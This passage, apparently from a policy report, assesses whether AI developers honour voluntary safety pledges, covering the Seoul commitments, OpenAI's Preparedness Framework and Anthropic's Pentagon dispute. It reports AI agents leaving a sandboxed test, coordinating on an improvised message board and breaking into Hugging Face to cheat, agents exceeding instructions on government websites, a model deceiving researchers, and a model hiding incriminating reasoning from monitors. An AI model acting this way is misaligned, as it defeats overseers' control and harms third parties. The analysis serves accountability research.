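Anthropic came closest to providing such a report. It kept a public page matching its practices to each of its voluntary commitments, and Wang and colleagues recommend that other developers do the same. In early March 2025, some weeks after President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed that the 2023 White House commitments had disappeared from the page. People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reports co-founder Jack Clark's written reply that this "isn't a change in substance", that the company was working on a fix, and that it still followed the commitments.

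Nothing suggests that Clark's answer was false. Anthropic left other Biden-era commitments on the page, such as those on AI-generated sexual images, which a company trying to please the new administration might also have removed. But the commitments had no inspector and no penalty, so they depended on outsiders remembering and checking them, and the page was the easiest place to check. Anthropic faced a few days of criticism over the removal. At least one outside group was watching closely enough to notice a quiet change, so the chance of detection is higher than a reader would expect from the text of the pledge.

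By July 2026 Anthropic had reorganised the page by subject and labelled most practices with the pledges they relate to. Five labels cite the Seoul commitments, but none cites the 2023 White House commitments. Outsiders can therefore no longer use the labels to check the White House commitments one by one, though Anthropic may still honour them, since most of its other pledges cover the same subjects.

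### The Seoul commitments

At a British summit in November 2023, four developers agreed to let the government test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had yet to provide that access. Governments met again at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Asked whether voluntary commitments were enough, the British government said the agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves".

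The new pledge was more specific than the White House one. Sixteen companies signed it, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that others joined by February 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists signatories from Europe, the Middle East and Asia as well as the large American firms, among them Mistral AI, G42, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai. Each company promised to do three main things:

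- publish a safety framework before the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025;
- set thresholds in it at which the risk from a model would become intolerable unless the company reduced it;
- refrain from developing or deploying a model if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds, a promise that Total Telecom's *UK puts AI safety in the spotlight at the AI Seoul Summit* also highlights.

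The last of these resembles the promise to pause in Anthropic's own policy at the time, but each company would set its own thresholds. A company could therefore make its promise easier to keep by setting high thresholds, much as a lab seeking an ISO 42001 certificate can choose how many dangerous answers to accept.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all published frameworks before they signed, so the first promise required nothing new of them. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had no framework when they signed, and they published theirs shortly before the Paris summit, around the date they had promised. This is better evidence of an effect than anything in the White House case. Elon Musk's company xAI had only a draft ready for the summit. It promised a final version within three months and took about six.

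Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, counted twelve companies with a framework in December 2025, ten months after the deadline. At least four of the original signatories had therefore still not published one. No government imposed a penalty on them, and the pledge did not provide for one.

### What the frameworks promise

A company can satisfy the first Seoul promise by publishing even a weak framework. Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI therefore scored what the twelve frameworks committed each company to do, using 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

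They also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that adopted the best practice found in any of the twelve frameworks on every criterion. Suppose there were only two criteria of equal weight. One company scores 80% and 0%, and another scores 10% and 60%. Their averages are 40% and 35%, but a company that copied the better practice on each would score 70%. For the twelve frameworks, the ceiling was 54%, three times the median score.

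| Part of the framework | What it should set out | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | How the company finds known and unknown dangers | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | How much risk it accepts and how it measures that risk | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | What safeguards it will use and how it checks them | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Who decides and who can challenge the decision | 20% | 75% |

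Rivals had already written down every practice that makes up the 54% ceiling, so a company that scores 18% cannot easily argue that nobody in the industry could promise more. This helps answer the objection that a young industry cannot yet meet the standards of aviation, though Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural at this stage. The gap is widest in governance, where a company needs no scientific breakthrough to improve. The median score for having a senior risk officer, for example, was zero, and only Anthropic described such a post in detail. Seven of the twelve companies also scored zero on involving internal auditors.

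The frameworks did worst on the most important part of the Seoul pledge, the promise to define intolerable risk. All of the companies scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how they would measure them. Most also promised to develop safeguards later instead of naming them in advance, and several measured risk relative to what competitors' models already made possible. If every company does that, each can cite the others to justify lower standards.

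The frameworks often qualified important actions with phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate". Suppose a framework states that the company may consider pausing development if a model crosses a threshold. If the model crosses it and managers discuss a pause but release the model the next day, the company has still kept its commitment. If the framework had required a pause until a named officer approved new safeguards, releasing the model without that approval would have been a breach, and a journalist with the right document could have proved it. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may be more useful for helping companies improve their own practices than for helping outsiders hold them to account.

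The scores are limited as measurements of safety. They rate companies' written frameworks, so a careful company with a thin framework scores badly, and a careless one can score well by making promises it does not keep. A framework earns credit for including a commitment, whether or not the commitment is good. The criteria also follow a risk management model that SaferAI's own researchers helped design, and a different model would have produced different scores. Anthropic's 34% is for a version of its policy that it no longer uses.

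### Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best-known dispute over the Seoul commitments arose when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the report that would normally describe its safety tests. Google called the release experimental and said it would publish the card when the model became generally available. Within days, however, anyone with a free account could use the model. Google published a short card in mid-April. Critics complained that it contained little about tests for severe risks, and Google released a fuller version at the end of the month.

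In late August, 60 British parliamentarians from several parties signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. The campaign group PauseAI organised the letter. Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that its models went through rigorous safety checks, including by Britain's AI Security Institute and other outside testers.

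Whether Google broke its Seoul pledge depends on how strictly one reads it. Companies promised to be open about how they were applying their frameworks, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets. They did not promise to publish the results for each model by the day of its release. On a strict reading, Google did not breach the text, although it was late by the industry's normal standards.

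The parliamentarians had a better case on the purpose of the pledge. A report on dangerous abilities is most useful before millions of people have the model, and much of that value is lost if a company can delay the report by calling a public release an experiment. The missing information mattered somewhat here, because Google later reported in its documentation that the model's cybersecurity skill had set off an early warning, though the model had not reached any of the company's danger thresholds.

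The older White House pledge might have given the critics a stronger case. Google had promised in it to publish reports, including safety tests, for "all new significant model public releases within scope", with no exception for experimental releases. Gemini 2.5 Pro led many rankings when it came out, so it was probably in scope even under the narrow wording of July 2023. But that pledge set no deadline either, and the administration that negotiated it had left office. It was also natural for British politicians to invoke a pledge made at a summit their own government had hosted.

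Nobody was responsible for deciding who was right. The release put Google ahead of its rivals, and the company faced some bad press for it five months later. A company that weighed only the competitive lead against the bad press would probably do the same again.

### The case for joint pledges

Governments still have good reasons to seek such pledges, including speed. Biden and Harris met the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in May 2023, and the companies signed in July. The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, but the Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models did not take effect until more than four years later. A law that set detailed rules for the concerns of 2021 would also have done little to address chatbots, which few people used then.

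Pledges are also easier to revise than laws. The White House text describes the testing of models as "an open area of scientific inquiry", and if a legislature had prescribed particular tests in 2023, it would have had to keep amending the law as advances in models made those tests outdated. In 2024, the White House negotiated separate commitments on AI-generated sexual images and gave Meta and Microsoft different duties to suit their platforms. Such tailoring is one of the changes Wang and colleagues recommend for future pledges.

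A pledge can also cover companies that no single legislature could bind. The Seoul signatories were based in North America, Europe, the United Arab Emirates, South Korea and China. A treaty among those countries would have taken years, and they might never have agreed on one.

Critics usually object that companies sign pledges to avoid laws. Wagner made that argument about corporate ethics in 2018, and it fits part of this history. The White House presented its commitments as a bridge to binding rules, but Congress did not pass them, and in the meantime the companies could cite their signatures. The Seoul pledge, by contrast, helped make safety frameworks a normal industry practice, which lawmakers then built on. California's law on large AI developers and the code of practice under the EU AI Act now both require frameworks.

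Future pledges could be much better with little extra effort. Wang and colleagues ask for commitments that are precise, suited to each company's business and publicly verifiable. To address insider threats, for instance, a company could promise to name the executive responsible for preventing theft by employees, publish each January how many people can copy its model weights, and let an outside firm confirm the figure. None of this would help a thief much, and anyone could see whether the company had done it.

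Precise wording matters even more when a law refers to a company's own promises. According to Stelling and colleagues, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but what counts as a violation is legally unclear. A company that has promised only to "consider" a pause would be hard to fine for not pausing.

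## OpenAI's promises on safety resources and dangerous models

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged a fifth of its computing power to research on controlling very powerful AI. Because the pledge included a number, it should be easier to check than a promise to "consider" a pause. People familiar with the research say OpenAI never delivered the computing power. In December 2023, OpenAI published the Preparedness Framework, which sets out what it will do when a model becomes dangerous. The framework faced its hardest test in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's systems.

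### A fifth of the computing power

OpenAI set up its superalignment team to work out how to control "superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than any person. Senior researchers Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team. In its announcement, quoted in Fortune (2024), OpenAI promised this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years. Compute is computing power, mostly from specialised chips in data centres.

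This promise would have been a strong signal if outsiders had been able to watch OpenAI keep it. Chips that a safety team is using can't train or run products, which a careless company would see as a pure loss, while a careful one would get research it wanted anyway. In CSET's scheme this would be an installment cost, because OpenAI would keep giving up the chips for four years.

The wording was ambiguous, however. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023. One natural reading is that the team would get 20,000 of them for four years, or 80,000 chip-years of computing. But OpenAI could reach the same total by giving the team 2,000 chips for the first three years and 74,000 in the fourth. On that schedule, nobody could prove a breach before July 2027. The phrase "to date" also meant that the amount would not grow as OpenAI acquired more chips. If OpenAI had a million chips by 2027,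 the team's 20,000 would be 2% of them. The wording also left unclear whether safety work by other teams would count.

In May 2024, half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that the team had never received the promised computing power. Sutskever and Leike resigned that month, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year into its planned four years. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". OpenAI said it was moving the team's members into its other research groups, and chief executive Sam Altman agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do. Neither response gave a figure for the computing power the team had received.

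Fortune's sources were anonymous, but their accounts fit what Leike wrote under his own name. OpenAI could have argued that it still had three years left to deliver, though it is hard to see how it could keep a promise to a team it had dissolved. OpenAI probably violated the intent of the pledge well before anyone could have shown a breach of its wording.

To check the pledge, an outsider would have needed to know how much compute OpenAI had secured in July 2023, how much the team used and which projects counted. OpenAI published none of this, and readers could not work out the team's share of the company's chips from its papers. Detecting a breach therefore depended on employees talking to journalists, which they did only as the team was falling apart. OpenAI could have made the pledge verifiable by letting an auditor see the totals and publish only the team's percentage each quarter, which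 would have told competitors little about the size of its data centres.

### High and Critical models

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Each kind has two thresholds.

| Ability | High | Critical |
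|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps people with basic training to make known biological or chemical threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important software flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack given only a general goal |
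| AI self-improvement | Helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | Fully automates AI research, or keeps progress at five times its 2024 pace for several months |

If a model reaches High, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it releases the model. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also needs such safeguards during development, even if it has no plans to release the model. It must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

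OpenAI's commitment to halt development is less strict than it sounds, because the framework describes possible safeguards for High models at length but contains no standard for Critical ones. OpenAI would have to write that standard just when it needed to meet it, and the halt could end once the standard was written. How long development stopped would depend on how demanding the company chose to be.

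OpenAI also judges its own compliance. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the tests and recommends what to do, but the chief executive or a designee makes the decision and can act without the group. Company leaders appoint the group's members for one-year terms. A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. Outside testers take part if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and they are available.

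### If a rival is less careful

The 2025 version added a clause that allows OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and acknowledge the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to prove it.

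OpenAI's reason is that its safeguards achieve less once a dangerous model is available elsewhere. Suppose its model blocks 95% of requests for help with cyberattacks, and a rival releases an equally capable model that blocks 50%. Many attackers will use the rival's model. OpenAI might then lower its rate to 80% so that fewer legitimate security workers are refused, and argue that this makes the world hardly more dangerous.

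Fortune (2025) reported that the clause was among the parts of the update that drew criticism. The Decoder noted that the update came shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews. The basic objection is that the clause lets the least careful developer set the level for everyone. If every company had such a clause, each could lower its safeguards to just above those of the worst competitor. The argument about attackers also holds only while the rival's model stays weak. If the rival raises its rate to 99% a month later, the attackers will return to OpenAI.

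OpenAI's clause is still narrower than the one Anthropic adopted in October 2024, which could apply when a competitor was only on track to pass a threshold. OpenAI has to confirm that the other developer has already built or released such a model, and announcing this publicly would invite the criticism it wants to avoid. A less noticed sentence elsewhere in the framework may matter more. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether ordinary safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models, and OpenAI does not have to disclose how much this influenced the decision. OpenAI could therefore lower its standards in response to a rival's carelessness without invoking the clause.

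### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models, mainly an unreleased research model, could exploit software flaws. It had intended the AI agents to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got online, shared discoveries on an improvised message board and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were largely trying to cheat on the test by finding its answers. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for the test.

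OpenAI had warnings before the break-in at Hugging Face. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and others reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) recounts that a security tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. In early July, the agents caused an outage. Security staff rebuilt the affected system, and the tests resumed because the leaders handling the outage did not understand what the message board meant. The break-in began within days.

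It is not clear that any of this breached the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had already rated its released model GPT-5.6 Sol as High in cybersecurity, and agents running that model played a smaller part in the incident. For models rated High, the framework requires safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour in "large-scale internal deployment", but it does not define the phrase, and OpenAI could say that a test is not a deployment. The framework also calls for tests on versions of a model that rarely refuse requests, because these show what a determined attacker could get the model to do. That is a sensible way to measure danger, but it means the most dangerous version of a model may be running inside the company before OpenAI decides whether to release the model.

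OpenAI also had much of the technology it needed. It was already using AI monitors to read the reasoning of many models in training and of most internal coding agents, but it did not use the monitors on these evaluations. OpenAI later estimated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. Outsiders who read the framework in June 2026 could not have known about this gap. OpenAI wrote afterwards that the incident "should never have occurred", and the incident has since led to lawsuits.

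### Why OpenAI paused training

OpenAI stopped some of its training that summer, and it is tempting to credit the Critical threshold for this. The dates tell a different story:

- **28 July:** Altman said the attack had forced OpenAI to pause model training, Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reported.
- **7 August:** In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said it could not rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, was Critical in cybersecurity. Astra had played no part in the attack. OpenAI paused any work on it that did not meet stricter security rules.
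- **18 August:** OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold.
- **28 August:** OpenAI restarted that large run, which was for future versions of Astra.
- **1 September:** OpenAI formally rated Astra Critical in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), and judged its safeguards good enough for release.
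- **3 September:** It released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

The pause began before OpenAI had reached any conclusion about Astra, and the large run had resumed before the company formally rated the model Critical. The attack was the main cause of the pause. In its explanation on 18 August, OpenAI cited both the attack and the evidence about Astra, and said it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

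The framework did affect how OpenAI handled Astra. On 7 August the company said it would slow the model's development as the framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). That day it also extended its monitoring to all of Astra's work with tools, and it later restricted the model's most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. It also gave its flagship product its most serious rating. A company that cared only about appearances might instead have spent months debating how many critical systems counted as "many" under the rating's definition.

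It is harder to settle whether OpenAI obeyed the rule to halt. On a strict reading, it should have stopped all work on Astra on 7 August and written a Critical standard before continuing. OpenAI stopped only the work that fell short of its new security rules. It could answer that "cannot rule out" is weaker than "has reached", and that the work that continued was secure enough. Both readings are defensible, which is a fault in the rule. OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 18 August 2026, when Astra may already have reached that level, OpenAI was still promising the update.

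The safeguards were ready by the time OpenAI gave Astra the formal rating, so the rating delayed nothing. Anthropic's November declaration on automated research fits the same pattern, as one would expect from Karnofsky's argument about incentives. Companies seem more willing to admit that a model is dangerous when the admission has few consequences for them.

The evidence that Astra's safeguards were sufficient came mostly from OpenAI's own tests, and some of it was good. In one test, modelled on the July incident, a model could attack the surrounding computer systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those systems in 56% of runs when its production safeguards were off, and Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests in a test of cybersecurity jailbreaks, against 59% for Sol. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was better than Sol at controlling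 its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When told to, Astra could sometimes carry out sabotage without the monitors noticing. OpenAI was relying partly on monitors that read this reasoning, so the disclosure weakened its case for release, and the company deserves credit for publishing it.

### What the pause cost

Fortune (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety concerns. OpenAI stressed that the pause did not cover all research, training or products. The new monitors add about 20% to the computing needed to run the models they watch. This figure happens to match the 2023 pledge, but it is a share of a much smaller total. It is also OpenAI's own estimate, and outsiders can't check it any better than they could check the pledge.

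Experts told Fortune that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Even the higher figure is about 0.2% of OpenAI's reported revenue of $6.7 billion from April to June. The delay to its largest training run probably cost far more. In *急踩刹车，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Liu (2026) reports that investors were already disappointed by how slowly OpenAI was growing compared with Anthropic. Altman said that a new model would still arrive soon and that the pause would affect later ones.

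Liu also describes online commenters who suspected marketing and pointed out that an outsider can't tell a pause for safety from a training run that was going badly. The same problem arose with Anthropic's early delay of Claude. Gina Neff, a Cambridge academic quoted by tbreak, described OpenAI's announcement as "the case for safety by press release" and questioned whether companies' own precautions are enough if no government supervises them. Mowshowitz, who had strongly criticized Anthropic's revisions, was "very happy to see this" but wanted details and follow-through.

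Dismissing the pause as pure marketing seems too harsh. The attack was real, two outside research organisations published investigations of the agents' behaviour, and OpenAI described its new controls in enough detail that a former employee could contradict it. But the pause is weak evidence that OpenAI's written promises bind it. A company without a framework might well have stopped training after its agents attacked another business, because a second attack would have been too damaging. The framework's rules made more difference afterwards, when OpenAI had to decide how to secure and release Astra.

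### A second pause and a cancelled model

On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that during the summer its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. Hours later it again paused training of its latest models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the agents did not appear to have exposed any non-public information. In one case they had found public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere without being asked to. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to have to pause again.

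These incidents took place in the summer, so they aren't evidence that the controls announced in August had failed. OpenAI did stop over something much less serious than a break-in, but it was again responding to an incident, and the Preparedness Framework has no rule about agents that repost public data. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed that the leading labs agree on common limits.

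A few days later OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites the Wall Street Journal for the decision, and *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites the New York Times. The company had expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, but in internal tests it tried to deceive researchers and did things outside its assigned tasks. OpenAI's safety head, Saachi Jain, said it did worse than its predecessor on two tests, one for staying within its authority and one for reporting its actions accurately, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

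This decision is better evidence of care than the August pause. The model had not attacked anyone, as far as the reports show, and OpenAI gave up an improved product that was weeks from launch. Few outsiders would have known about the two test results if OpenAI had released the model and described them mildly. But OpenAI was under intense scrutiny after the summer's incidents, and another one involving a model it knew to be deceptive would have been very expensive, so a company guided by money alone might have made the same choice that month.

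The framework gave OpenAI's safety staff an argument for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. It requires safeguards against harmful actions by a Critical model itself, and it says that evidence that the model follows instructions and shows few signs of deception can help show that those safeguards are sufficient. But it sets no pass mark for either of the tests that Jain described, and it leaves the final decision to the chief executive. At a less turbulent time, OpenAI could have accepted the same two results, released the model and still maintained that it had kept its promise.

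## Anthropic's refusals of revenue: the Pentagon contract and Claude Mythos

Releasing GPT-6.1 Astra might have cost OpenAI more than cancelling it did. Anthropic has turned down revenue three times, and its refusals look more expensive. It delayed its first chatbot in 2022, refused terms the Pentagon demanded in February 2026, and withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from the public that April. A careless company should be reluctant to give up money, so these refusals could be stronger evidence of care than a pledge or a certificate. The strength of that evidence depends on what Anthropic expected to lose and gain by refusing.

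### The delay of Claude in 2022

In the summer of 2022, Anthropic had about 50 employees and had just finished training Claude. Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic* recounts that chief executive Dario Amodei knew a release could bring the company fame and fortune but worried about the consequences and decided against it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. In a podcast interview that NDTV reported in February 2026, Amodei said Anthropic had feared setting off an arms race that would leave too little time to build such systems safely. He also called the decision "very commercially expensive", according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026).

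CSET's 2023 brief on costly signals classed the delay as an installment cost, because Anthropic gave up revenue it could not recover. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* quotes the brief's judgement that Anthropic had shown it was willing to avoid "exactly the kind of frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release seemed to spur. The brief added that Anthropic had aimed to promote industry norms, not to gain market share later.

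That last claim is about motive, and the main evidence for it is Anthropic's own account. The timing gives it some support, because the brief appeared more than a year after Amodei's decision, and a company that wanted publicity could have found a quicker way to get it. The delay did little to prevent a race, since ChatGPT started one within months, but Amodei could not have known that in the summer of 2022.

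The passage also caused trouble at OpenAI, where Helen Toner, who co-wrote the brief, sat on the nonprofit board that controlled the company. Sam Altman reprimanded her in an email and said the brief put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company, according to a New York Times account that Futurism summarises. Toner told the board that she wished she had phrased things better, and explained that she had been writing for academics.

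According to a New Yorker source cited by The Decoder, Altman then tried to get Toner removed from the board. He evidently believed that a few paragraphs comparing two companies' safety signals could do OpenAI real harm. When the directors compared notes, they concluded that Altman had misrepresented some of them as supporting Toner's removal. Altman reportedly called the approach "ham-fisted" but not manipulative. The board dismissed him in November 2023, having lost trust in him more generally. Fortune (2024) reports that Altman returned after staff threatened to leave en masse, and that Toner resigned.

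### The two uses Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the dispute that followed, mostly from undisputed facts. Anthropic's terms for military users were already looser than its commercial terms, allowing, for example, offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence.

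In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all remaining restrictions on its use of Claude and allow it "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, Anthropic believed that AI makes things possible that existing law "was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

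On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a "supply chain risk" and bar it from working with the department, the department's partners or any other agency. Alternatively, Hegseth might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February, saying the company could not "in good conscience" agree.

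The government carried out the first threat. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that no American company had received one before.

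The two restrictions existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, and it had no technical way to change or shut down a model after delivering it. The refusal is therefore good evidence of what Anthropic would agree to, but the restrictions gave the public little assurance about what the military did with Claude.

### What rivals did

Hegseth had told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised such concerns. Shortly after the deadline, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon and said it had secured all the safety terms Anthropic wanted, plus others. In *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, Duffy lists OpenAI's three prohibited uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI had also negotiated some structural limits, which Duffy considers significant,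 but if the government broke the terms, OpenAI's only remedy was to end the contract.

Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the safety measures in OpenAI's deal were "safety theater". But Anthropic's own restrictions had much the same weakness, because it could not detect a breach either. The clearest difference between the two companies is that Anthropic had kept its terms when threatened.

Duffy complains that large contractors and investors said almost nothing in public. But the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief supporting Anthropic that employees of OpenAI and Google signed in a personal capacity. In June, according to Chatham House, a national security directive told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. Any rival that wanted to copy Anthropic's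 refusal would now know in advance that it could lose its government contracts.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws.

| | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Law the Pentagon used | A defence procurement law on national security systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
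| First ruling | 26 March: suspended the government's measures | 8 April: declined to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: found the measures unlawful | 25 September: upheld the designation by two votes to one |
| What came next | Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) expected the government to appeal | Anthropic asked on 13 October for a rehearing, and the case was still open in November |

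In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that officials had punished Anthropic for publicly criticising the government. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon had kept negotiating after the designation, with one official writing on 4 March that the two sides were "very close". She also noted that agencies were discussing work with Anthropic on its new model. Both the negotiations and these discussions are inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage.

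Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its view that Claude presented a national security risk. At the hearing in May, two judges had stressed how unpredictable AI models are. One called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

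According to MeriTalk, the two courts' initial split in April meant that Anthropic could not get Pentagon contracts and contractors could not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Contractors could still use it for other work, and civilian agencies could keep buying it. The September ruling left the Pentagon's own exclusion in place.

Some people see the refusal itself as irresponsible. Joel Thayer of AFPI, a think tank that supported the government in court, argues that a company may decline the government's business but cannot become embedded in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". This is a serious objection because Amodei, unlike elected officials, does not answer to voters. Duffy, who thinks the designation was an abuse of power, agrees that a company's terms of service should not determine how the military uses AI, and wants Congress to decide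 instead. Anthropic answers that it knows how its models fail. It also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, which gave it much less of a veto than if it had tried to stop the Pentagon from leaving.

### What the refusal cost

The agreement was worth at most $100 million a year. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached $30 billion by April, more than triple the figure at the end of 2025. That earlier figure was therefore below $10 billion, so the agreement was worth perhaps 1% of sales at the time, or slightly more.

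The threatened ban was a much bigger danger to Anthropic than losing that one customer. Anthropic told the district court that if all the measures stood, it would lose 50 to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and that its total revenue for 2026 would fall by "multiple billions of dollars". Anthropic had reason to estimate its losses on the high side because it was seeking relief from the court. But more than a hundred business customers did contact it with doubts about the consequences of working with it, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

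Most of the feared loss apparently did not happen, partly because Lin suspended the measures within a month. According to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, Anthropic was on course by August for $65 billion in annual revenue. Fortune credits the growth to Claude Code, the company's programming tool, which would have sold well anyway, so the growth doesn't show that the refusal was good for business. Some customers may have chosen Anthropic because they admired its stand, while others stayed away, and we can't tell from total sales which group was larger.

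### The same day as version 3.0

The meeting with Hegseth took place on the day Anthropic published the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that dropped the promise to pause. Purnell's *Anthropic drops hallmark safety pledge in race with AI peers* called the change "one of the most dramatic policy shifts in the AI industry yet". Several observers linked the two events, and Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge* asserted that the timing was no coincidence. It quoted Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, who told Axios that Anthropic was the most striking example of a company giving in to its incentives because it had always talked "such a big game about safety". Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute said the company was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself.

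An Anthropic spokeswoman said the policy change had nothing to do with the Pentagon, according to TBPN Digest's *Anthropic dials back core safety commitments* (2026). That is believable, because Karnofsky had been pushing for the change since well before the talks with the Pentagon began. The change would also have been a strange concession, because Hegseth wanted Anthropic to stop restricting how the military used Claude and had not asked it to train models faster.

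The two decisions are consistent if Anthropic was protecting its place among the leading developers, which it could have lost during a long pause but could keep without the Pentagon contract. They are also consistent with Anthropic's own explanation that pausing alone would not have made the world safer. Either way, someone worried about catastrophic risks learned more that day from Anthropic dropping its pause commitment than from the Pentagon dispute, which showed only that Anthropic would keep two restrictions on a customer.

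### Withholding Claude Mythos

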